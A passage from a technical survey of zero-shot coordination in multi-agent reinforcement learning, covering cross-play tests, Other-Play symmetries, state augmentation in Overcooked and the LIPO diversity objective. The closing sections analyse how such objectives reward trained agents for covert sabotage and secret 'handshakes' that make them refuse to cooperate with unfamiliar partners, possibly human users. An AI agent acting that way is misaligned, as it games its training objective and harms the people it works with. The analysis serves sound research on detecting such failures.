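| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

The prediction is 19 everywhere in the A–B block, 15 everywhere in the C–D block and 0 elsewhere, with a mean squared error of 1.25.

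Sriraman and colleagues point out that a diagonal W makes two strong assumptions: a policy's compatibility with one convention must be independent of its compatibility with another, and any two followers of the same convention must be compatible. The second assumption fails when the players need different roles and nothing in the game assigns them, as with the two driverless taxis that should serve different groups of passengers. Two policies that always serve opposite groups each score 1 with a copy of themselves and 2 with each other. But if the w values are not negative, the formula can never predict a higher score for a pair than for the better of its members with its own copy. Row clustering has a different problem with this game, because it groups policies that a third player could treat alike, and these do not necessarily play well together. Two taxis that always take the passengers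 home have identical rows and end up in one cluster, although they are poor partners for each other.

To test both methods, Sriraman and colleagues designed a matrix game with four conventions that give the same reward but differ in how easy they are to find. Two conventions have one action each, one has two compatible actions, and one has six. Self-play mostly found the six-action convention. They then trained generalists on the original pool and on versions that gave each discovered convention equal weight, and tested them with partners spread evenly over the four conventions. Equal weighting raised the return by up to 40%. Spectral clustering and k-means, a simpler clustering method, both recovered a nearly even spread.

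Both methods need the number of conventions in advance. Performance was best with the correct number, four, and fell when the number was too low, though every setting tested still beat the original pool. Factorisation was the more robust method when the number was too high. These results show the methods can recover conventions a designer built into a simple game, but the test pool was not designed to include brittle policies or saboteurs.

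### Relabelled conventions

Compatibility treats driving on the left and on the right as two conventions. This is the right answer for someone who has to meet oncoming traffic, but not for someone who claims to have discovered a new way to drive. To set aside differences in labelling, Hu and colleagues define a symmetry φ as a one-to-one relabelling of a game's states, actions and observations that leaves its rules unchanged. For example, the probability of each transition must stay the same:

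P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

Here s is a state, a is an action and s′ is the next state. Similar equations must hold for rewards and observations. If a robot has to reach the middle of a square room, swapping left and right is a symmetry, provided that the swap applies to the robot's movements as well as to the map. The relabelled policy φ(π) takes action φ(a) after history φ(τ) with the same probability that π takes a after τ.

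Hu and colleagues' training method, Other-Play, rewards a policy for its average return with relabelled versions of itself:

maximise the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all symmetries φ

In practice, each player sees the game under its own random relabelling in every training episode, so the players cannot rely on shared labels.

In their lever game, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a point if they choose the same one, so choosing at random earns 0.1 on average. Suppose one lever is worth only 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine levers worth 1, but separate runs settle independently, so policies from two runs can expect to earn 1/9, or about 0.11, together. No symmetry of the game can swap the 0.9 lever with another, because no other lever has the same value. A policy that chooses it therefore earns 0.9 with every relabelled copy of itself, and Other-Play selects that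 policy. Over 30 seeds, self-play policies earned 1 in training but failed with each other, while Other-Play policies earned 0.9 both in training and with each other.

The five colours in Hanabi can be rearranged in 120 ways. Other-Play raised the Simplified Action Decoder's average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and barely changed its self-play score. Cross-play rose from 17.65 to 22.07 with the variant that also predicts whether cards are playable. Incompatible uses of colour therefore seem to account for much, but not all, of the original gap between self-play and cross-play scores. One Other-Play policy used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Rearranging the colours leaves this rule unchanged, so a policy that gives colour hints another meaning is not a relabelled version of this one.

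Treutlein and colleagues studied this remaining ambiguity in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), using a two-stage lever game. In a version with two levers and one point per match, the players see each other's first choice before choosing again. If they have no assigned roles and share no labels, they must each choose at random in the first round. After a match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and either plan guarantees a second match. After a mismatch, they choose at random again. Two players with the same plan earn 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25 points on average, while a repeater paired with a switcher earns 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.75. A repeater is still a repeater when the levers are swapped, so the two plans belong to different equivalence classes, which are sets of policies that relabelling can turn into one another.

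Other-Play gives both plans the same score and may choose either. Treutlein and colleagues proved that, in their two-stage game, any version of Other-Play that doesn't always choose from the same class is suboptimal. They added a tie-breaking rule so that separate runs would choose the same class.

Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, note that the ambiguity disappears with three levers. After a match, repeating is the only clear plan, because "switch" would leave two levers to choose from. After a mismatch, exactly one lever is unused. The expected return is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3.

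Muglich and colleagues also propose a broader kind of symmetry, called an expected return symmetry. It need not preserve the game's rules; it only has to turn every policy that is optimal in self-play into another such policy. The policies considered also explore a little, so that their behaviour in unusual situations counts. In one example, two players earn the same total by matching on either action, but the two matches lead through different states. Swapping the actions changes the rules, so it isn't an ordinary symmetry, but it still turns one optimal convention into the other.

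They trained five Hanabi policies by each of three methods, all based on a standard learning algorithm called independent PPO:

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Other-Play with all 120 colour permutations | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-Play with 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |

The learned symmetries made the policies much more compatible, but this doesn't mean that most of the incompatible policies were relabelled copies. Muglich and colleagues want their symmetries to group together policies whose strategies really differ, since a policy trained to work with the whole group will then suit more partners. That makes the symmetries too broad for deciding whether a convention is new. The method can also reduce the gap between self-play and cross-play mainly by making self-play worse. On one layout of OvercookedV2, a revised version of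 the Overcooked benchmark, average cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8 while self-play fell from 162 to 28.

### Testing a candidate under permutation

To check whether a candidate c is a relabelled version of a known policy r, researchers can compute

max over φ of J(c, φ(r))

If the result is within ε of the weaker of the two self-play scores, the candidate is compatible with a relabelled version of r and is probably not a new plan. In the lever game, a policy that always pulls lever 3 earns nothing with one that always pulls lever 7. But a symmetry maps lever 7 to lever 3, and the relabelled pair earns 1. No symmetry maps the 0.9 lever to any other lever, so a policy that chooses it counts as different.

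A practical version of the test has four steps:

1. List the symmetries of the game, including exchanges of seats if the players' positions are interchangeable.
2. Pair the candidate with every relabelled version of every known policy, without retraining either. Relabelling one partner is enough, because Hu and colleagues show that applying the same symmetry to both leaves the return unchanged. Two-player Hanabi thus needs 120 pairings per known policy instead of 120 × 120.
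3. Choose the best relabelling for each known policy.
4. Measure its score again on new games, because the highest of 120 noisy averages will tend to be too high.

If nobody has listed the symmetries, a program can search for them. One of Muglich and colleagues' methods freezes two policies and searches for the relabelling of one that maximises their cross-play score. The relabelling can involve a neural network that transforms observations. A flexible enough network might translate between two different plans, so it is important to check that any relabelling found this way leaves the game's rules unchanged.

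A match is good evidence that the candidate's usual play is an old plan, but the lack of a match doesn't show that the plan is new, because a brittle policy may fail with all 120 versions of a known partner for the same reason it failed with the original.

### What one partner can do with both

Cross-play scores depend on how two frozen policies treat each other, and neither may be able to adjust. Another approach is to ask how well a third policy could do with both. The following measure does not come from any of the papers above:

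V(a, b) = ½[maxₓ J(x, a) + max_y J(y, b)] − max_z ½[J(z, a) + J(z, b)]

The first part is the average return when a and b are each paired with a best response. The second is the best average return that a single policy z can get with both, without being given its partner's identity. V is never negative, because z cannot beat the best response to either partner. It is zero if one policy is a best response to both. If z were given its partner's identity in advance, it could play the right best response every time, so V is the average return lost by not having that information.

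V is zero or close to zero for the two Overcooked teams that differ only in their routes. It is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for one meeting between a left-hand and a right-hand driver, because z has to choose a side.

Memory changes the result if players meet more than once. Suppose z makes n trips with the same driver. If z cannot remember earlier trips, it does no better than always keeping to one side, and V is n/2. If it can remember, it learns the partner's side on the first trip and drives correctly from then on, so V is 0.5 in total, or 0.5/n per trip. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, each model's shuffled lever numbers stay fixed from round to round, so memory is useful there too. Reports of V therefore need to include the length of the game and what z can remember. If z can recognise its partner before it has to commit, V can be zero even for two incompatible conventions.

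A handshake can make V positive even when the underlying plans are the same. In the two-stage handshake game, z must signal before it can tell whether its partner is Handshake-a or Handshake-b, so it earns 10 with one and 0 with the other, and V is 10 − 5 = 5. If the game is repeated and the policies let z try again each round, z loses only in the first round, and V remains 5 in total. If a failed handshake makes the partner idle for the rest of the game, the loss is 5 per round, and memory doesn't help.

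V is more informative when it is zero. Handshake-a and Always-Work score −1 together, but a policy that signals a and then always works earns 10 with each of them. V is therefore zero, and the two policies do not require conflicting behaviour from a partner.

Estimating V for trained policies takes three training runs, one with a, one with b and one with an even mixture of both. If the mixture run stops too early, the estimate will be too high, and if either of the other runs stops too early, it will be too low. A cross-play matrix gives a rough first estimate. In the four-policy matrix above, A and C earn an average of 18 with their own copies. The best single partner for both is A, with an average of (20 + 1)/2 = 10.5, so the estimate is 18 − 10.5 = 7.5. For A and B, the estimate is only 1. If the self-play scores are already the highest possible with each policy, these estimates are upper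 limits on V, because a newly trained z might do better with the mixture than any policy in the pool.

### Coverage and the choice of reference set

Rahman and colleagues define the minimum coverage set as the smallest set of policies that includes a best response to every partner the game allows. In the driving game, the set has two members, left and right. In Blind Bandits with k = 3, the first player also needs only two policies, such as LLL and RLL, even though 17 combinations of choices earn a reward.

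If V(a, b) is positive, no single policy is a best response to both partners, so a coverage set needs at least two members. A group of three or more partners may still need more than one policy even if V is zero for every pair. Suppose that policies x and y are the best responses to one partner, y and z to another, and x and z to a third. Each pair of partners shares a best response, so V is zero for every pair, but no policy is a best response to all three.

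A minimum coverage set can be much larger than the number of useful conventions, because it must contain a best response to every partner, including unreasonable ones. For example, some partners might cooperate only if the other player's first m actions match a secret password, with two possible actions at each step. There are 2ᵐ passwords, and each requires its own best response, so ten-step passwords require at least 1,024 policies for a single job.

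Researchers rarely want to cover every possible partner, and they usually measure a candidate against a finite reference set. Sarkar and colleagues show how the value of a new convention depends on this set. If a test partner follows convention c with probability p(c), adding c to reference set R improves the score of the best available match by at least

p(c) × [J(c, c) − max over r in R of J(c, r)]

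In the four-policy matrix, the bracket for D is 16 − 2 = 14 if the reference set contains only A, but 16 − 14 = 2 if it also contains C, so D loses most of its novelty without changing. The factor p(c) matters too, because a saboteur can have a large bracket while almost no real partner behaves like it. Even an ordinary policy that is new to a pool may not match how people play. When 25 people played Coordination Ring with an agent trained on eight conventions, a classifier matched 20 of them most often to the first convention, three to the eighth, two to the third and none to the other five.

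A small reference set can easily miss a known convention. If each self-play run has a 10% chance of reaching that convention, 12 runs will all miss it 28% of the time (0.9¹²), and 40 runs will all miss it 1.5% of the time. More runs help only if the training method can find the convention. In Hu and colleagues' lever game, self-play maximises return, so it never settles on the 0.9 lever. A policy that chose this lever would look new compared with any number of self-play runs, even though Other-Play finds it every time.

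## Failure in unfamiliar states

A policy can also look new because a stranger's harmless habits lead it into states it never met in training.

### How a harmless habit causes a breakdown

The original Overcooked benchmark allows policies to become this narrow. Both cooks start every episode in the same places, and an action always has the same effect in the same state. Gessler and colleagues point out that in a game without randomness, a team can play optimally by following a fixed sequence of actions, regardless of what it observes. Policies try some random actions during training, but these mostly lead to states close to the usual ones.

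Suppose a stranger leaves a plate on a counter that is normally empty. The policy's neural network still outputs a probability for every action, but training has never rewarded or penalised what it does in this state, so whether it acts sensibly depends partly on luck. Gessler and colleagues saw this in trained agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online for people to play with. Even in Cramped Room, the simplest layout, the agents stopped making progress when a person put plates on several counters, although they were capable of every step needed to make more soup. Some stood still in a corner, and others kept putting an onion on a counter and picking it up again.

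These breakdowns lower the score a lot because they tend to last. Suppose a team would normally make ten deliveries, but before each one there is a 10% chance that the stranger's habit leaves a cook stuck for the rest of the episode. The team then makes 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰ deliveries on average, or about 5.9. At 20 points per delivery, the average score drops from 200 to about 117.

### The Button Game and the Cat-Dog game

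Gessler and colleagues isolate this kind of failure in a small game with two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees a pet, either a cat or a dog, and presses one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N bulbs. Counting from 0, button a lights bulb 2a for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the pet. Both players gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong.

An even-numbered bulb always means a cat and an odd-numbered one always means a dog, so Bob never needs to know which button Alice prefers. But if his training partner always presses button 2, he sees only bulbs 4 and 5. A stranger who always presses button 0 will light bulb 0 or bulb 1, and Bob has learned nothing about either. Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs in self-play, and the agents succeeded with their own partners but failed with agents from other pairs. They also trained a Bob with an Alice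 who pressed buttons at random. This Bob saw every bulb during training and scored perfectly in all pairings.

Each self-play pair earns the maximum of 10, so it is a Nash equilibrium. Trembling-hand perfection requires good choices even after rare slips. It excludes a Bob who guesses wrongly when he sees a bulb the pair doesn't use, because if Alice occasionally presses another button, a correct guess earns 20 points more than a wrong one.

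The measure V from the previous section, the average return lost because one policy must suit two partners, differs between the two seats. It is zero for any two of the Alices, because a Bob who distinguishes even from odd is a best response to both. But suppose one Bob has learned only bulbs 4 and 5, another has learned only bulbs 0 and 1, and both guess "cat" for every other bulb. An Alice who must suit both Bobs can signal a cat to both but a dog to only one, so she earns 5 on average instead of 10, and V is 5. A positive V can therefore come from brittleness in the frozen partners, even when the game contains no conflict between conventions.

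The Button Game is adapted from the Cat-Dog game, in which the conflict is real. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) describes a version where Alice has a single light, which she can switch on or leave off. She can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for a reward of 1 point. Bob can guess the pet, with the same rewards as before, or decline to guess for a reward of 0.5 points.

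Nothing in the rules links the light to either pet. In ten self-play runs, some pairs used "on" for a dog and others used it for a cat. Agents paired from different runs earned 10 when their codes matched and lost 10 when their codes were opposite. Wider state coverage would not help, because every Bob has often seen the light both on and off and has learned a firm response to each. A Bob who might meet an Alice with either code can do no better than decline to guess, which earns 0.5. V for two such Alices is therefore 9.5.

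Off-belief learning trains a policy to interpret its partner's past actions as if a random player had chosen them. In the Cat-Dog game, Bob therefore learns nothing from the light, so Alice gives up points to remove the barrier, and the two earn 5 in both self-play and cross-play. Separate runs can thus work together without agreeing on a code, but they earn only half of the best self-play score in this game, though they match it in the Button Game.

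### Starting self-play from other teams' states

Gessler and colleagues then asked which of these two games Overcooked resembles. If policies fail with strangers because they meet unfamiliar states, then training them in those states should help, even if they never train with a stranger. Their procedure, called state augmentation, has four steps:

1. Create ten policies that differ only in random seed.
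2. Play the policies in pairs, and save every tenth state in a buffer.
3. Train each policy with a copy of itself, starting every episode from a state drawn at random from the buffer.
4. Empty the buffer and return to step 2, until the policies have gone through ten rounds.

For comparison, they trained ten policies by ordinary self-play, with the same settings and number of training steps. They then ran all pairings within each group of ten for 500 episodes.

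Two different policies play together only while the buffer is being filled, and neither learns from those games, so they cannot develop a shared convention by practising together. However, they share the buffer, and its states reflect what other policies do. If one policy sends both cooks clockwise around a kitchen and another sends them anticlockwise, each will sometimes start an episode in the middle of the other's plan and may learn to continue that plan as well as its own.

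### Results in the five original layouts

These are the average scores, with the gaps as Gessler and colleagues report them:

| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Self-play, augmented | Cross-play, augmented | Gap, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
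| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |

The clearest result comes from Forced Coordination, where the cooks work on opposite sides of a counter and have to pass each other what they need. Some pairs of ordinary policies averaged less than one delivery per episode. State augmentation closed 87% of the gap while the self-play score barely changed, so generally better play cannot explain the improvement. In Counter Circuit, the gap fell by 58%, and no pairing failed completely any more.

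Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Overcooked is "largely attributable to poor state coverage". For Coordination Ring, whether the results support this depends on which self-play score is the baseline. State augmentation narrowed the gap by only 40%, from 118 points to 71. But it more than doubled the cross-play score, to 198, recovering 102 of the 118 points that had separated it from the old self-play score of 214. Much of the remaining 71-point gap exists because some policies found a more efficient way to play, which earned them about 300 points in self-play.

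Pairing stronger policies with weaker ones also creates a gap between self-play and cross-play scores. Suppose that six of the augmented policies scored 305 in self-play and four scored 215, which would give roughly the reported average and spread. If every pair did as well as its weaker member does in self-play, the average cross-play score would be 245. This would account for 24 of the 71 points. The other 47 could come from incompatible plans or from states that the policies still handle badly. "Largely" is thus a fair description of Forced Coordination and a reasonable one of Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring, poor coverage explains the complete failures, but the experiment does not show how much of the rest it explains.

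A later result suggests that the rest is not a necessary conflict either. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 333 in self-play and 316 in cross-play in Coordination Ring. The method penalises some partners for entering certain states, so that they find other ways to do the task, and trains the main policy with these partners and with copies of itself. It therefore changes the partners as well as the states. Without the penalised partners, cross-play in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38.

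The gaps also depend heavily on the training set-up. Kang and colleagues trained their own ordinary self-play policies with independent PPO, the same basic algorithm that Gessler and colleagues used, and got much larger gaps:

| Layout | Gap in Gessler and colleagues | Gap in Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 2 | 66 |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 190 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 126 |
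| Coordination Ring | 118 | 246 |

The gap was 2 in one study and 66 in the other, and the rules of the kitchens cannot explain the difference. The gap depends on both the training method and the game, so a figure from one study is a poor baseline for a candidate policy from another.

A small gap also doesn't show that policies have good state coverage. If all seeds learn similar routines, their policies will rarely put each other in unfamiliar states. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tested policies in Cramped Room with partners from outside the training method. After training with MAPPO, a standard multi-agent algorithm, the policies scored about 11 points with competent scripted partners, about 52 points less than before training. Across all the test partners, they spent 28% of the time colliding with their partner or blocked by it. The training lasted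 only 92,160 steps, compared with 30 million for Kang and colleagues' self-play policies, so the result may reflect early training more than the behaviour of finished policies. The paper attributes the failure to rigid conventions, but policies could collide just as often if they had never met a cook on an unfamiliar route during training.

### Layouts with hidden information

In the original layouts, both cooks see the whole kitchen and neither has to tell the other anything. Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to make communication necessary. Each cook sees only two cells in every direction, starting positions are random, and only one cook can see which of two recipes to make. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so a cook cannot score well by alternating between the two recipes.

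The three types of layout each come in a simple and a larger version. In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can accept a penalty to press a button that shows the other cook the recipe. In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct and can use this to work out a code as they play. In Demo Cook, they have neither the button nor this feedback, so the other cook must infer the recipe from the ingredients the informed cook handles.

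Gessler and colleagues compared four training methods with ten seeds each. The table gives the cross-play score, followed by the gap in brackets:

| Layout | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 (210) | −17 (176) | 4 (116) | 46 (22) |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 (175) | −16 (183) | −9 (131) | 6 (79) |
| Test-Time Simple | −81 (220) | −55 (230) | −3 (131) | 6 (25) |
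| Test-Time Wide | −30 (220) | −12 (142) | −11 (193) | 23 (68) |
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 (138) | 112 (54) | 47 (96) | 1 (25) |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 (140) | 60 (138) | 62 (104) | 13 (31) |

State augmentation left most of the gaps large. In Grounded Coordination Ring, the gap rose slightly, from 175 to 183. In Test-Time Wide, it fell from 220 to 142, but mostly because self-play fell from 194 to 137, while cross-play rose by only 18 points. The gaps under Fictitious Co-Play were small because its self-play scores were already low, between 22 and 95, and had little room to fall.

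Recordings of the games support an explanation based on conventions. Self-play policies signalled the recipe by, for example, placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With strangers, they often stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup. The negative scores also fit this explanation. A pair that just gets stuck scores zero, so a pair can score below zero only by delivering wrong soups, which happens when one player misreads the other's signals.

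Other-Play trained the policies with the two ingredients randomly swapped, but large gaps remained. One reason may be that some codes still work after a swap. For example, "cook what is on the counter" and "cook the other one" both keep their meaning, but they contradict each other.

Demo Cook Simple is the exception, as its gap fell from 138 to 54. The informed cook's actions there have a natural meaning, since someone who puts an onion in the pot is probably making onion soup. Once a policy can cope with a stranger's movements, it may be able to infer the recipe without a special code. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses this layout to test communication through behaviour. But better state coverage alone removes most of the gap there, so a new method has to outperform state augmentation before its gains can be attributed to better communication.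 The paper also centres each policy's view on one agent to help it generalise, which could also reduce failures in unfamiliar states.

The persistent gaps are weaker evidence of conventions than they appear, because state augmentation restores a state but not the history behind it. The policies in OvercookedV2 have a memory that is blank at the start of each episode. A policy that starts from a saved state may see an onion on the counter but has no memory of a stranger putting it there. In a real game with that stranger, it would have this memory, and the combination of state and memory could still be unfamiliar. The missing history matters much less in layouts where both players see everything, because the current state contains all they need.

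### What a smaller gap rules out

If state augmentation closes a gap without lowering self-play scores, policies from separate runs can work together and still score just as well, so conflict between them was not inherent to the game. The two teams' plans may have been compatible even before augmentation, as in the Button Game.

The original policies may also have had incompatible conventions. State augmentation produces new policies, which may have learned to recognise and join in with several plans, or may all have settled on the same one. A gap can close even when there are clearly many conventions, as in Kang and colleagues' Multi-Destination Spread. Four agents start in the centre of a grid and have to reach four different goals, so there are 24 ways to assign agents to goals. Ordinary self-play policies scored 990 with their own copies and 77 with others. Policies trained with state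 blocking, described above, scored 982 and 957. All 24 assignments are still possible, but an agent that watches where the others are going can take the goal that is left.

Finding out whether two original policies were incompatible requires testing those policies themselves, for example by estimating V. Even then, a brittle partner can look like one with a different convention, as the two Bobs show.

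A gap that remains is harder to interpret. It may reflect a real conflict, as in the Cat-Dog game, but training may also have stopped too early, the buffer may have missed important states, or the policies may differ in skill. Gessler and colleagues' first network design could not learn to play well in the new layouts, so low scores with it would have shown only that the network was inadequate. Their final self-play policies averaged 164 in Grounded Coordination Ring, so a lack of basic ability does not explain the failures with unfamiliar partners.

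### Why the same training can remove sabotage

State augmentation can also remove deliberate failures. If an episode starts from a state that strangers produced, the handshake may already have failed, even though the saboteur is paired with a copy of itself. Refusing to cooperate then lowers the policy's training reward, so training discourages the refusal.

Take the two-stage handshake game, in which both players working earns 10, one working alone costs 1 and idling together earns 0. Suppose that two copies of a policy start at the second stage after mismatched signals, and each works with probability p. Their average return is

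10p² − 2p(1 − p) = 12p² − 2p

This increases with p when p is above 1/12. A new policy that works about half the time will therefore learn to work after mismatched signals as well as matched ones, and the handshake loses its effect. A fully trained saboteur that works less than 1/12 of the time in this situation could keep idling, so the outcome depends on whether augmentation begins before or after the handshake forms.

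Mixed-play, which Sarkar and colleagues designed as a defence against handshakes, relies on much the same idea as augmentation. Better cross-play after augmentation is therefore consistent with either an accidental failure or one that training rewarded. Accident is more likely in Gessler and colleagues' experiment, because ordinary self-play never rewards a policy for failing with unfamiliar partners. Candidates trained with a diversity term may have been rewarded for such failures.

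### Unit tests for single situations

Researchers were concerned about unfamiliar states in Overcooked before state augmentation was introduced. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where programmers check a program on specific difficult inputs. They placed a policy in situations where the right behaviour was obvious, such as finding a finished soup on the counter, and measured how often it did the right thing within a time limit.

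Some of their tests measure robustness to states, where the right action is the same whoever the partner is. Others measure robustness to partners, for example by checking whether the policy moves out of the way of a cook that keeps trying to deliver a soup. A third group requires memory, for example to notice that the partner has stopped moving and take over its work. The first group is especially useful for diagnosing a candidate, because a policy that ignores a finished soup it should deliver has a weakness that no difference in conventions can explain.

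Knott and colleagues trained policies with models of human players and tried starting episodes from states in recorded games between people. These "diverse starts" raised scores on almost all types of test, but the average reward with 20 held-out partners stayed about the same or fell, depending on the type of human model used in training. The average score can therefore fail to reflect better state coverage, which may even lower it. No trained policy passed more than 65% of the tests. A hand-designed planner passed 86% of the state tests and 95% of the partner tests that did not require memory, so the tests were not impossible. Knott and colleagues stress that passing every test would still not prove a policy robust, because nobody can list every unusual situation.

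### Training in many kitchens

Knott and colleagues suggested that real robustness might also require training in different layouts. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens. They trained each policy only with its own copy but kept changing the kitchen. These policies had a higher average cross-play score on the five original layouts, which they had never trained on, than policies trained on those layouts with ordinary self-play or Fictitious Co-Play.

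Jha and colleagues saw that high cross-play scores could also arise if all seeds happened to adopt the same strategy, such as always moving clockwise. So they also paired policies from different training methods, and their method still performed best. In games with people, its policies also collided with their partners least often.

In Kang and colleagues' own comparison, the benefit of this method varied by layout. In Coordination Ring, the cross-play score rose from 41 with ordinary self-play training to 175. In Counter Circuit, it rose only from 32 to 52, while the self-play score fell from 158 to 82. The gap between the two scores in Counter Circuit therefore shrank from 126 to 30 mostly because self-play got worse.

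Conventions can survive even this much variety. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a game in which two players must go to the same one of two goals and stay there. They moved the goals around during training and held some locations back for testing. Self-play policies trained this way coped well with new locations when they had a familiar partner, but their scores dropped with a new partner, because they had learned how to reach a goal but not which one a stranger would choose. When both the locations and the partner were new, they earned about half as much as policies that had also trained with varied partners.

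Zhang and colleagues also looked for conventions in Overcooked policies trained across many kitchens. In one Counter Circuit situation, a cook holding an onion stands just below a pot. Some policies tended to move left, while others tended to move up or use the pot. This shows that the policies act differently, but not that a partner would have to treat them differently.

Other self-play experiments have found hardly any gap. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), separately trained copies of the R3D2 agent scored about as well with each other as with themselves, although Hanabi offers plenty of room for private codes. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports the same for driving policies from five seeds. These policies may have no arbitrary conventions, or all the seeds may have learned the same ones. Cross-play between seeds cannot distinguish these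 two cases, because if every policy keeps right, none is tested with a driver who keeps left.

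## Sabotage and handshakes

Unlike ordinary self-play, some methods for producing varied partners reward a policy for scoring badly with policies from other runs.

### The cross-play objective

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023) introduced the best-known of these methods, LIPO, in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*. If A is the policy in training and B is another policy, LIPO maximises

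J(A, A) − λJ(A, B)

The first term rewards skill and the second penalises compatibility, with λ as the weight of the penalty. In games with two different roles, A and B each contain a policy for both roles. When several policies train together, the penalty uses A's highest cross-play score with any of the others:

J(A, A) − λ × max over B of J(A, B)

A can then reduce the penalty only by becoming less compatible with the policy it suits best.

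The method relies on a proof that incompatible policies are not similar. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) gives a version with an explicit margin. If a fixed partner e earns J(e, b) with policy b and less than (1 − ε)J(e, b) with another policy, the two policies are more than ε apart. For example, a drop from 200 points to below 180 shows that they are more than 0.1 apart. But a saboteur also behaves differently from the policy it sabotages, so the result holds for both saboteurs and new conventions.

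Charakorn and colleagues tested LIPO in two versions of a one-step matrix game and two versions of Point Mass Rendezvous, in which agents have to meet at a landmark. In all four, LIPO found more solutions than the comparison methods and was better at finding solutions with less reward than the best one. In one version of Rendezvous, four policies were enough to find every landmark. This is good evidence that the solutions differ, because anyone can see which landmark a team goes to.

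Charakorn and colleagues' evidence from a version of Overcooked with several recipes is harder to interpret. They list the preferences of eight policies from a single run. Two preferred tomato and carrot salad, and two preferred chopped lettuce, so the eight policies had six different preferences. The recipes alone do not show whether two teams that make the same salad divide the work in incompatible ways or refuse to work with each other, which LIPO would also reward.

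Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that LIPO gives agents an incentive to act adversarially towards agents that behave differently, and that such agents might refuse to cooperate with a human user. They expected a generalist trained with these agents to learn to comply with its partner. *Diversity Is Not All You Need* (Charakorn et al., 2024) reports that partners produced by minimising cross-play are diverse and specialised but overfit, which makes them less useful for training. Generalists became more robust when they trained with new partners that had learned the specialised behaviour without the overfitting.

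### An action that only hurts strangers

Under LIPO's objective, changing a policy pays off whenever

λ × (points lost in cross-play) > points lost in self-play

This condition does not depend on whether the policy's plan is new. Lauffer and colleagues show the consequences in a game where one player picks a row, the other picks a column at the same time, and both receive the amount in the cell:

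| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose two teams train together, one playing A and C and the other playing B and E. Each team earns 1. If they swap column players, A meets E and B meets C, and both pairings earn 0. The objective is the sum of the two teams' scores minus λ times the sum of the mixed pairings' scores, which is 2 − λ(0 + 0) = 2.

If the first team's column player switches from C to D, the team earns 0.9 instead of 1. A still earns 0 with E, but B now earns −1 with D, so the objective becomes 1.9 − λ(0 − 1) = 1.9 + λ. Sabotage scores higher once λ exceeds 0.1. At λ = 0.25, the value Lauffer and colleagues used in their experiments, sabotage scores 2.15.

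D is worse than C whichever row the partner picks, so the switch cannot improve coordination with any partner. Yet it makes the cross-play matrix look more like evidence of a new convention, because the average self-play score falls only from 1 to 0.95 while the average cross-play score falls from 0 to −0.5, which widens the gap between them from 1 to 1.45.

The Nash test detects this saboteur because its column player could gain 0.1 by switching back to C. But if A and D together earned 1 instead of 0.9, sabotage would not lower the self-play score. The objective would be 2 + λ, and sabotage would win for any positive λ. A and D would also be a Nash equilibrium. Trembling-hand perfection would still exclude D, because C does better whenever the row player picks B by mistake.

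### How a handshake forms

In games with many steps, a policy can learn sabotage without lowering its self-play score if it sabotages only in situations that never arise when it plays with its own copy. Ordinary self-play leaves behaviour in these situations arbitrary, but training that penalises high cross-play scores rewards the policy for behaving harmfully in them.

In the two-stage handshake game, both players earn 10 if both work and lose 1 if only one does. Suppose the existing policy always works. A new policy that also always works scores 10 − 10λ under LIPO's objective. Handshake-a, which works only if both players send signal a, earns 10 with a copy of itself and −1 with the existing policy, so it scores 10 + λ, which is higher for every positive λ.

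In the Overcooked example from Sarkar and colleagues, a plate left in an odd place serves as the signal. A stranger has no reason to pick it up and carries on fetching onions. The policy can then sabotage the game by doing nothing for the rest of the episode. Because the plate stays in view, even a policy without memory can react to it. Apart from the plate, the two teams may cook in the same way.

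The handshake only has to lose less reward than the penalty it avoids. Suppose a new policy could score 200 both with a copy of itself and with the existing policy, and λ is 0.5. Cooperating with both gives 200 − 0.5 × 200 = 100. If the handshake loses one delivery in self-play, worth 20 points, and sabotage reduces the cross-play score to zero, the policy gets 180.

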